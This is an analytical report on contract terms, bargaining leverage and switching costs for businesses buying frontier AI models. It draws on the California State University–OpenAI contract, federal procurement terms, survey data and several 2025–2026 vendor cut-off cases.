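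In February, Amazon (2026) reported its investment in OpenAI and described a cloud-services arrangement and a joint collaboration between the two companies. The contract it attached was its letter promising to buy shares, *Equity Commitment* (2026), which omits passages that Amazon considered immaterial and private.

OpenAI rents computing power from CoreWeave, a cloud company, under a *Master Services Agreement* that defines CoreWeave's acceptable use policy as the one "in the form attached as Exhibit B". OpenAI gives its own customers a web address for the equivalent rules. A buyer that asks OpenAI to attach its safety framework to an order form is therefore asking for the kind of attachment OpenAI has itself received as a buyer.

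None of these filings is a contract to supply a frontier model to an ordinary business. Anthropic's listing documents may be more useful, because a company going public also has to file its material contracts, and a cloud firm's agreement to resell Claude might count as one.

### California State University's contract with OpenAI

The most detailed public contract is between OpenAI and California State University (CSU), a public university system. They signed it on 17 January 2025, and the news organisation CalMatters hosts a copy. CSU agreed to pay $16.92 million for ChatGPT Education, covering 40,000 users for the first half of 2025 and 500,000 users for the year to June 2026. That works out at $8 per user per month in the first period and $2.50 in the second.

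The contract is based on an OpenAI form dated November 2024, to which the parties added pages of university terms. The nearest published text for comparison is OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025, so some differences may come from changes OpenAI made to its form between those dates. Other clauses call OpenAI "Contractor" and almost certainly came from the university.

CSU did well on ordinary commercial points. The contract voids all click-through terms and does not let OpenAI amend it alone. OpenAI may not use the university's content to train any model. Disputes go to the courts in San Francisco instead of arbitration, and OpenAI may suspend the service for a breach only if the university fails to fix it. The liability cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, whereas the cap in the May 2025 text does.

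CSU's contract is useful to a safety-minded buyer mainly because it includes several mechanisms that a safety clause needs, though it applies them to other subjects.

| Mechanism | Subject in CSU's contract | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before weakening a document | OpenAI's security measures | 60 days' notice, five business days to end the contract, and a refund |
| Incident notice | Unauthorised use or disclosure of university data | A written report within 72 hours of becoming aware, including the cause and the remedy |
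| Outside testing | Whether disabled people can use the product | Independent audits, with the results shared, and a right to leave if OpenAI does not fix a serious deficiency within 90 days |
| A breach that counts as material automatically | Confidentiality of university data | Any failure to comply |
| Insurance | Data breaches | $10 million of cyber cover |

The sample clause on safety frameworks asks for 30 days' notice before the vendor weakens a listed commitment. Vendors are likely to object to this, but the first row shows that OpenAI agreed to give CSU 60 days' notice of changes to its security document.

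The accessibility term in OpenAI's contract with CSU is the closest parallel to outside evaluation. OpenAI warrants that third parties audit its products against federal accessibility standards, and it shares the results with CSU. If an audit shows that the product would put the university in breach of its legal duties, OpenAI has 90 days to fix the problem, and CSU decides "in its reasonable discretion" whether it has. A clause on dangerous capabilities could copy nearly all of this, but it would need better exit terms. If CSU leaves over accessibility, the contract treats this as termination for convenience and doesn't promise a refund, as it does when the university leaves over OpenAI's security measures.

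The term in the fourth row is one sentence in CSU's contract. A similar sentence about safety promises would have removed the insurer's main risk in the $10 million example.

None of these mechanisms covers the dangers of the model itself. CSU's contract does not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and incorporates the same policies as the standard agreement. CSU has no right to see evaluations of a model's capabilities. The order form guarantees a list of product features but does not fix a model version. The university also accepted the ban on bypassing "safety mitigations", with no exception for testing.

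The incident clause has the same limit. The Medicare portal breach happened twelve days before CSU's contract term was due to end, but OpenAI was not required to notify the university.

Copying CSU's contract also carries a risk, because its order of precedence puts the order form last, below OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's service-specific terms and usage policies would therefore have overridden any safety promise CSU had written into its order form. The May 2025 agreement puts the order form first, so a buyer renewing a contract from 2024 or early 2025 should check which order it has.

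The contract does not show whether CSU asked for safety terms and OpenAI refused them. The university's additions look like the general conditions it applies to many suppliers. They require car insurance, forbid the use of sweatshop labour, and bar OpenAI from knowingly giving anyone who uses illegal drugs access to university records. An institution's general conditions go into its contracts whatever it is buying. If CSU's had included a safety framework, OpenAI would at least have had to respond.

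The parties also agreed to work together in good faith, for the first sixty days, on any further terms CSU needed. A buyer under pressure to sign could use the same kind of clause to postpone negotiating its safety schedule, but a promise to collaborate does not oblige the vendor to accept any terms.

### What changed for the US government

The federal purchasing schedule shows how far OpenAI moved for a much larger buyer. Besides dropping the customer's indemnity and its own power to make material changes alone, OpenAI made several other concessions in the April 2026 government version:

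- It must report a personal data breach within 72 hours, a deadline missing from its commercial data addendum.
- Disputes follow federal procedure instead of arbitration, and OpenAI must keep supplying the service while a dispute continues.
- A minimum commitment gives way to the federal rules that let an agency end a contract for its own convenience.
- The twelve-month cap does not apply to death or personal injury caused by "Licensor's" negligence.

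The last of these comes closest to covering a dangerous model, but it helps only if the agency itself has a claim, because the agreement still denies rights to third parties. The sentence uses "Licensor", which is not the agreement's term for OpenAI. This suggests that it came from the government's standard software terms and was not written with AI in mind.

The government addendum replaces terms that are "inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations". Other terms are largely unchanged, including the usage restrictions, the documentation warranty and the basic twelve-month cap. The list of policies still does not include the Preparedness Framework.

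A warranty partly replaces the deleted indemnity. Agencies warrant that the applications they build will not give rise to any third party's claim against OpenAI. If an agency's chatbot provoked a lawsuit against OpenAI, the agency would have broken that warranty. The liability cap would normally limit what the agency owed, but it does not limit the commercial indemnity.

The document's new safety duties fall on the customer. An agency that builds on OpenAI's models in the environment approved for federal use must restrict its chat applications by topic or tie them to trusted documents. It must also screen content for abuse and tell OpenAI if it sees a notable spike in severe cases. A person must review code written by the model before it goes into production. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI does not promise in return to tell the agency about severe abuse it detects elsewhere.

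Private companies' signed documents become public less often and are less informative. Eigen Inc., which makes the software product Stack AI, has published the data processing addendum it signed with OpenAI in April 2023. The addendum appears to be OpenAI's standard form and covers personal data, so it provides no evidence about safety terms.

### Figures on AI vendors' contracts

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, by Olga Mack, an affiliate of Stanford Law School's centre for legal technology, CodeX, compares AI vendors with the wider software market. Mack used some of the data that TermScout, which certifies software contracts as fair to customers, holds on thousands of agreements. The table compares her figures with the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic.

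| Term | AI vendors | Software generally | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the service matches its documentation | 17% | 42% | OpenAI gives one; Anthropic does not |
| Promise to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% | Anthropic promises this for its supply of the services; OpenAI makes no general promise |
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% | Both give one |
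| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% | Both have one |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% | Both have one, with exceptions |
| Right to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% | OpenAI may not improve its services with customer content unless the customer agrees |

The 58% figure comes from the trade site PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses*. Mack's text gives only the 33%.

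In these figures, AI vendors promise less than other software companies and claim more rights to use customer data, but the last column shows that the figures are a poor guide to frontier vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic both give an indemnity that two-thirds of the sampled AI vendors withhold. OpenAI also limits its use of customer data more tightly than the 92% figure suggests, though a strict scorer might still count it in that 92% because it reserves the right to use content to prevent abuse.

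Mack describes the AI contracts as a "sampling" and does not state how many there were, which vendors wrote them or when. The "thousands" of agreements are TermScout's whole collection. The smallest sample that could produce all five of her distinct AI percentages is 24 contracts, of which 4, 8, 9, 21 and 22 would have the various terms, though a larger sample could produce them too. If there were 24, the 17% for documentation warranties would be consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 36%. The difference from the 42% for other software would probably still be real, but the difference on legal compliance would be doubtful.

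The sample also appears to consist of vendors' published forms, because those are what TermScout rates and certifies. If so, it shows vendors' opening terms but not what customers obtain through negotiation.

Secondary accounts have obscured these limits. PYMNTS describes TermScout, a private company, as coming from the Stanford centre and calls the results "the Stanford analysis", which gives them the authority of a university study. PYMNTS also concludes from the 33% figure that most enterprise customers have no contractual remedy if a model's output infringes someone's rights. That does not follow, because the figure is a share of vendors, not customers. If the vendors that give the indemnity have most of the customers, most customers are covered.

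TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses out of its fairness scores because the market has no standard to compare them with. Some vendors ban training on customer data, others reserve broad rights to it, and many contracts never mention the subject. TermScout therefore offers a separate certificate based on whether a vendor has clearly addressed seven subjects, including security and incident response, communication about changes or incidents, and adherence to evolving good practice.

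A promise to follow a safety framework could fit under the last of these, but the certificate does not compare how much protection vendors give. A certified vendor may have clearly disclosed that it promises very little. TermScout also sells certification to the vendors it assesses, so buyers have good reason to read the clauses themselves.

### A baseline from signed software contracts

Common Paper's platform records which of the company's free standard terms the parties change before signing. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies. These include confidentiality and product-trial agreements as well as the cloud service agreements relevant here, which the report does not count separately. Each year's figures cover the twelve months to June.

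Unlike Mack's data, these are signed contracts. They show which terms buyers and sellers of ordinary software have recently changed:

| Term in cloud service agreements | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training AI with the customer's data | Under 1% | 14% |
| Negotiated change to the standard AI terms | Under 4% | 20% |
| Automatic price increases | 23% | 13% |
| Any insurance requirement | 11% | 13% |
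| Service level agreement, such as an uptime target | 29% | 26% |

The first row shows that a new kind of AI clause can spread quickly once buyers want it. Bans on training were almost unknown in 2024 but appeared in 11% of contracts by 2025. The share of contracts that expressly let the vendor train stayed at about 3%. Common Paper's standard text allows training on aggregated data with identities removed, so a customer that wants a ban has to ask for one.

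Common Paper found that vendors are also adding more clauses that make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output, similar to clause 4.3 of OpenAI's agreement. Customers requested every kind of insurance more often except errors and omissions.

The share of contracts with some uncapped liability rose from 1.1% in 2025 to 10.2% in 2026. A real increase of that size would matter a good deal to a buyer seeking substantial damages for a broken safety promise, but a ninefold rise in one year is suspicious. Part of it may be due to the new version of Common Paper's standard agreement, released in 2025. The uncapped claims are also mostly for extreme conduct such as fraud and gross negligence, which OpenAI's standard terms already partly exclude from the cap.

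The companies in this sample chose a free template, so they are probably smaller on average than the firms that negotiate with OpenAI. This may explain why only 13% of their contracts require insurance, which large customers routinely ask for. The report does not measure terms on safety incidents or outside testing of models.

### What buyers ask for and what they get

Lawyers' published advice is better evidence of what buyers ask for than of what they obtain. In advice summarised by PYMNTS, Juanita DeLoach, a partner at the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, recommends limits on using a customer's data, prompts and outputs to train models that serve others. She also advises buyers to define training data, settle who owns the patterns a model derives from their data, and require notice before the vendor changes the model. The notice requirement is the only item on her list that would help with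 safety, and it would mainly protect the buyer's own systems.

Steve Hind, co-founder of the AI company Lorikeet, told Common Paper that his customers' lawyers had become more sophisticated about training clauses within six months. They now ask where data goes and what each company in the chain may keep. Hind sells to these customers, so he sees the requests directly, but he also benefits from appearing to meet them.

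The evidence of buyers' success is strongest on data use. CSU obtained a flat ban on training, OpenAI's standard terms already restrict it, and a growing number of ordinary software contracts ban it. The main frontier vendors offer all buyers a basic copyright indemnity, though buyers may still have to negotiate over the exceptions.

Price is clearly negotiable at scale. CSU's price fell by more than two-thirds when it moved from 40,000 to 500,000 users, and it could renew at the lower price as long as it did not cut its licences by more than half. CSU got less on reliability. Its contract guarantees features equal to those of other education customers but sets no uptime target in its main terms or order form.

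Consultants who negotiate software prices publish accounts of the discounts and concessions they have won from AI vendors. These accounts advertise the consultants' services, and readers usually cannot check them against a signed contract. They may suggest requests worth making but are weak evidence of what vendors accept.

Some customers get information without a contract clause requiring it. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on how much they disclose, noted that some developers had given customers, at their request, more information than they gave the public. The 2025 edition reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100, although it used new indicators and added companies. The score measures public disclosure, so private disclosure could have risen or fallen.

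Receiving such information does not give a customer a right to it, and the vendor can stop supplying it. A sentence in the order form requiring the vendor to keep providing it would be a modest request, since the vendor has already shown that it can.

### Promises to follow a safety framework

Neither CSU's contract nor the federal terms require OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, and no other public contract is known to bind a frontier vendor to its safety framework. Lawyers who publish advice on AI contracts rarely suggest asking for such a promise, which may explain why contracts lack one.

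Two contracts are too few to show that vendors never agree to this promise. If one negotiated contract in ten contained it, two contracts picked at random would both lack it 81% of the time. It would take 29 randomly picked contracts, all without the promise, to reject that one-in-ten rate at the usual 5% level.

Public contracts are also an unrepresentative sample because they come from public bodies, whose additions tend to follow purchasing law. A bank or a software company with a large spending commitment might well have negotiated different terms, which confidentiality would keep from public view. CSU also signed eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack gave buyers a prominent reason to worry about a vendor's internal testing.

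CSU, buying for half a million users, changed dozens of terms in its contract, and the federal government made OpenAI give up its indemnity and its power to rewrite the agreement. Neither buyer got a promise about dangerous capabilities. A smaller buyer should therefore not assume that such promises are already standard, or that a vendor's sales staff will have approved wording ready.

State universities and agencies probably hold more contracts like CSU's, which outsiders may be able to obtain under public-records laws. A private buyer can also ask the vendor to state in writing whether it has promised any other customer that it will follow its safety framework. The vendor may decline, but it could confirm such a promise without naming the customer, and the buyer could then ask for the same wording.

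## Whether the buyer can leave: switching costs, several vendors and bargaining power

A vendor that has never promised a customer that it will follow its own safety framework will probably not start unless refusing would harm it, most likely through the loss of the account. Exit leverage is the bargaining power a buyer gets from being able to leave at a bearable cost, and it depends on the vendor's finances as well as the buyer's.

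### A worked model

Suppose a vendor earns $50 billion a year in revenue and keeps half of each customer's payments as profit. Four customers ask for a clause requiring it to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Agreeing would cost the vendor about $2 million, mostly because other customers would then want the same clause. A rival vendor already offers this clause.

A customer's threat to leave is credible if, over one year, going without the clause would cost it more than switching. The threat will sway the vendor if losing the customer would reduce its profit that year by more than $2 million.

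| Customer | Spend | Cost of switching | Cost of lacking the clause | Vendor's lost profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | $1 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | Threat is a bluff |
| Medical software company | $1 million | $400,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | Vendor lets it go |
| Retail chain | $100 million | $15 million | $5 million | $50 million | Threat is a bluff |
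| Bank | $100 million | $15 million | $30 million | $50 million | Vendor agrees |

Only the bank gets the clause. The medical software company would leave without it, because hospitals won't buy its product without the promise, but it brings in only 0.002% of the vendor's revenue. The retail chain is big enough to matter, but leaving would cost it $15 million to avoid a $5 million loss. The vendor might believe the chain's threat to leave anyway, though it can see from its own records how much of the chain's software depends on the vendor's models.

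A longer period helps the buyer, because it pays the switching cost only once but bears the loss from the missing clause every year. Over five years that loss would cost the engineering firm $500,000, which would make its threat to leave credible. If the firm left, the vendor would still lose only $2.5 million in profit over those years, barely more than the clause would cost it.

The bank's success also depends on whether a rival vendor offers the clause. If none did, the bank would spend $15 million to switch and still not have the clause, so threatening to leave would give it no leverage, however much business it could move.

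### What makes up the cost of switching

The engineering firm's $400,000 might break down like this:

| Part | What the firm has to do again | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewrite instructions for the new model and check its answers | $100,000 |
| Fine-tuned models | Train a new model on the firm's examples | $50,000 |
| Agents and tool integrations | Reconnect agents to its software and reset their permissions | $150,000 |
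| Staff habits | Retrain people and rewrite internal guides | $40,000 |
| Security approvals | Review the new vendor's security, privacy and contract | $60,000 |
| Minimum commitment | Pay whatever it still owes the old vendor | Nothing at renewal, but $500,000 halfway through a year's commitment |

The last row can outweigh all the others, so a buyer has the most leverage just before it renews. It also gains leverage when the vendor retires a model. The firm would then have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and retrain its fine-tuned model even if it stayed, so leaving would add only the other $250,000 in costs.

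Agents probably add most to these costs. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard, now lets many agents connect to outside tools in the same way, which should make the connections easier to move. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that this does not end the dependence. They write about specialist software firms whose products general-purpose agents can use. Without a firm's consent, the company that runs the agent can build its own version of the firm's product, steer the agent towards a competitor, or learn from how people use the product.

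Hydari and Muzaffar's idea of "rule debt" applies to ordinary buyers too. A company builds up rule debt when it moves business rules out of maintained systems and into prompts and instructions for agents. Suppose a hospital tells its agent in a prompt to send any unusual opioid dose to a pharmacist. If the hospital changes vendor, somebody has to remember that the rule exists, find it and test whether the new model follows it. A buyer can limit the problem by keeping its rules, test cases and logs in its own systems. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure what moving costs.

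*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) gives a similar list for programmers, adding project rules and an agent's stored memory, but again without figures.

The surveys mostly measure how often companies switch vendors rather than what switching costs them. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Only 11% had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had made no change. High switching costs could explain this, but so could customer satisfaction. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers the same year. Some said changing models had become harder as they built agents, because they had tuned long sets of instructions to one model.

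### What the EU's switching rules cover

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required providers of "data processing services" to help customers switch. The term covers rented computing power and software that runs over the internet, and it probably covers hosted AI models. The Act applies to anyone who provides these services to customers in the EU, so the vendor's choice of Irish law makes no difference.

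Under the Act, the contract must let the customer start switching on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move and hand over the customer's exportable data. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

These rights would save the engineering firm little of the $400,000. Exportable data includes the customer's inputs and the service's outputs, so the firm could take its prompts, files and training examples. It probably could not take its fine-tuned model, because the Act excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The Act also does not require anyone to make the new model behave like the old one. Providers have to help customers reach comparable results only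 for basic infrastructure, such as rented servers.

The Act may help more with a minimum commitment. Its recitals allow a fixed-term contract to include "proportionate" penalties for leaving early. OpenAI's clause 11.3 makes the whole unpaid commitment due, and a European customer could argue that this is disproportionate. The Act does not define "proportionate", so the argument could fail. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed lighter switching rules for custom-made services and smaller providers, so a buyer should check the current text.

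### How concentrated the market is

Menlo Ventures published the most quoted estimate of vendors' market shares in December 2025. It gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21% of what companies spent on models to build into their own software. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out subscriptions to finished products such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI is strong.

The payments company Ramp instead measures the share of its American business customers that pay each vendor any amount. In late 2025, more than twice as many paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic. Both findings could be right if Anthropic had fewer customers who each spent more. Both are also a year old, so a buyer should not rely on the exact order of the vendors.

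The finding that the market is concentrated is probably more reliable than the ranking. US competition authorities measure concentration by summing the squares of the market shares, and their merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the three largest vendors alone give 2,770.

Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023. Switching alone is unlikely to explain how a vendor could lose almost half its share in two years, since only about one customer in nine switches each year. Companies probably leave old projects where they are and give new ones to a different vendor. If so, a vendor is more at risk of losing a customer's next project than its existing ones, and a buyer should ask for safety terms while it is deciding where to place a large new project.

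### Buying from several vendors

Many companies already use more than one model. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 37% of the chief information officers used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. That figure may overstate how many have a real alternative, because five models could all come from two vendors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies.

Using a second vendor can make a buyer's threat to move its work credible. Suppose the retail chain already runs some of its work on a rival's model and could move half of the rest for $2 million. Moving that half would avoid half of the chain's $5 million loss, or $2.5 million, so the move would pay for itself. The vendor would lose $25 million in profit.

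A company can reach several vendors through a gateway, software that passes each request to one of several models. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock offer a similar choice under one contract. The engineering firm would save much of its $60,000 in approvals this way, and some of the $150,000 for integrations, but it would still have to adapt and test its prompts for each model.

Routing can also cut the bill, because the gateway can send easy requests to a cheaper model. If the engineering firm sent 60% of its usage to a model that costs a fifth as much, its yearly bill would fall from $1 million to $520,000. The 2024 paper RouteLLM reported that its routing system saved more than 85% on one benchmark but only 35% on another, compared with sending everything to GPT-4, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. The models it tested are now old, and the gap between the two benchmarks suggests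 that a buyer has to measure the savings on its own work.

Each extra model adds safety work, though. The hospital that tested one model on discharge letters would have to test every model that might write them and follow incident notices from every vendor. It would also have to trust the company that runs the gateway with its prompts. For letters like these, the hospital might do better to keep one approved model in use and a second one tested and ready.

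#### Leverage on price and on terms

Which vendor leads can change within weeks. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Each company claimed the best results on some important tests. A buyer that can move its work quickly benefits from this competition, and vendors know that a lower price may keep it from moving.

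Vendors have less reason to compete on safety terms than on price, because a discount can stay confidential and affects one account, while a promise about how the vendor tests its models concerns every customer that uses them. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out their safety frameworks, so a customer would not fix that omission by switching from one to the other.

This can change quickly once one vendor concedes. Microsoft offered customers of its AI assistants protection against copyright claims in September 2023. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. After Microsoft's offer, customers of the other three who were worried about copyright could switch vendors to get protection, and by December they could get it without switching.

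A buyer that wants a safety promise may do better to ask a vendor that is trying to win its business. In the worked model, the bank's current vendor agrees to a safety clause to keep $50 million a year in profit. A rival that doesn't yet offer such a clause could gain the same $50 million by being the first to do so, and the bank would then have an alternative to show its current vendor.

### When the vendor leaves

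Vendors can also cut off customers, sometimes for reasons unrelated to anything the customer did.

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Claude returned to the product. Two months after the restriction, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to *Access Revoked*, from the newsletter AI Central. *Access Revoked* presents both decisions as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing ones. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, which was still independent when Anthropic restricted its access.

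#### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a code editor, offers programmers models from several developers. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which already owned the model developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them, and its own "new level of accountability" for Astra, its forthcoming model. This is partly a safety argument, but OpenAI and Musk's companies are also rivals with a long history of lawsuits, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

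Cursor's custom contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control (a change in Cursor's ownership). The shutoff date fell exactly ninety days after SpaceX completed the purchase, so the limit was probably ninety days. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said it would supply no future models in the meantime, so the cut-off began at once for programmers who wanted the newest model.

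Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models because it used several vendors. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reported that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to the editor, although some of Cursor's features work only with models that Cursor itself supplies, according to Popular AI.

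OpenAI did not carry out its plan. On 12 November it extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The editor now has the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement puts stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company has disclosed the price or published the protections.

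OpenAI has cited technical progress by the two teams but has not fully explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX may have hoped to sell OpenAI space in its data centres. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats these guesses but warns that nothing confirms them. If either guess is right, SpaceX got this result because of advantages that few customers have.

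An ordinary buyer should check its contract for a change-of-control clause before it agrees to a sale or merger, and ask the vendor to limit the clause to acquisitions by named competitors. It should also ask to keep receiving new models during the notice period. A company whose programmers used Cursor could not have negotiated these terms with OpenAI, because its contract was with Cursor.

#### Claude Fable 5

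Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

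Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic replied that the flaws found with this technique were minor and that other public models could find them too. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks, with an added filter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the filter blocks prompts linked to the technique and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter stops more than 99% of such attempts.

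No contract could have overridden a government order and kept Fable 5 available. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a buyer could have switched to one of those or to another developer's model. In the restored version, Opus 4.8 now answers requests that the filter catches, which matters to a buyer that has approved only Fable 5.

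### Who has real leverage

The cloud firms have more power over a frontier developer than any ordinary customer, because they supply it with computing power as well as sales. The Fable 5 case suggests how far this power can go. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, a second-hand account, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped to escalate the problem and that talks about it reached the US Treasury Secretary. Anthropic reportedly disputed how serious the problem was when asked to fix it, and the government issued its order. Anthropic then added the filter, promised more testing before release and started paying outsiders to report weaknesses. Nothing suggests that Amazon used its contract to get these changes.

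A customer also gains leverage by supplying its vendor. The research company IDC (2026) thinks access to SpaceX's computing power probably influenced Anthropic's decision to keep supplying Cursor, even though SpaceX owns a competing developer. Clubic cites a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. If so, Anthropic could hardly treat SpaceX as an ordinary customer.

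Very large buyers have the next most bargaining power, as the concessions that California State University and the US government won from OpenAI suggest. DORA gives banks and insurers in the EU a different kind of power. A bank that cannot lawfully use an AI model without an audit right is like the bank in the worked model, for which lacking the clause costs more than leaving. Every vendor that wants to sell to EU banks faces the same requirement, so the bank does not need to find a rival vendor that has already agreed to it.

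But buyers can use leverage for any purpose, and the only publicly known safety-related term in OpenAI's new deal with SpaceX restricts the customer. SpaceX may have obtained promises in return, but neither company has mentioned any.

### Why buyers may not spend their leverage on safety

A buyer that can win only one concession may not choose a safety term. Suppose a vendor offers a bank either a 5% discount, worth $5 million a year, or a promise to let outside evaluators test each model before release. The promise might spare the public $20 million a year in expected harm but save the bank only $200,000. Choosing it would leave the bank $4.8 million a year worse off, so its purchasing managers would probably take the discount.

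*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyzes a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The AI model lowers the companies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice, which damage their reputations or bring fines. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then bargains with each company separately over the fee, and each company decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the companies compete for customers.

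In this setting, the provider earns a return on safety only through the fees. If a safer model saves a travel agency $100 and the two have equal bargaining power, the fee rises by roughly $50 and the agency keeps the rest. The provider therefore spends less on safety than would be best for itself and the agencies together. If the agencies also do safety training, the provider's safety level in Tsoy's formulas is a fraction f^(1/(1−ρ)) of the best level. Here f is the share of the gain that reaches the provider, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's safety training carries over to the agencies' tasks.

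With f and ρ both at one half, the provider reaches only a quarter of the best level. This assumes a flat fee, with usage charged at cost. If the agencies pay by usage, as many buyers of frontier models do, f is smaller because a higher price per use also discourages use. With ten agencies selling moderately similar services, the provider would reach about a sixth of the best level.

The agencies would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but no single agency has a good reason to pay, because its competitors would get the same safer model for free. An agency does have a reason to train its own version, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than a competitor's attracts customers. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads companies to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's profit. For a buyer of a frontier model, the equivalent would be to pay for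 filters and tests on its own application and leave the vendor's safeguards to someone else.

Tsoy assumes that the companies are similar and, in the main analysis, that there is only one provider, so the results do not show how competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would change a provider's spending. The model covers everyday errors that more training can reduce but leaves out catastrophic risks. The companies in it care about safety because they pay for the accidents.

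When a model helps someone attack a hospital that has no connection with the buyer, the buyer may pay nothing. If accidents cost buyers nothing in Tsoy's formulas, neither they nor the provider spends anything on extra safety. Buyers' incentives to reduce catastrophic risks are therefore probably weaker than in the published results.

Regulation can change this. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces total investment, and it raises investment when the minimum is higher than the level the market would reach alone. Very strict rules could cut profits so far that companies stop using the AI model or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic because outsiders can see little of a vendor's testing.

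A buyer that wants to protect outsiders can look for promises that cost the vendor little. In the worked model, the medical software company failed to get its clause because the clause would have cost the vendor $2 million, while the account earned the vendor $500,000 a year. If the company asked only for a copy of each notice the vendor already sends to public authorities, agreeing might cost the vendor $200,000, and the vendor would do better to agree than to lose the account.
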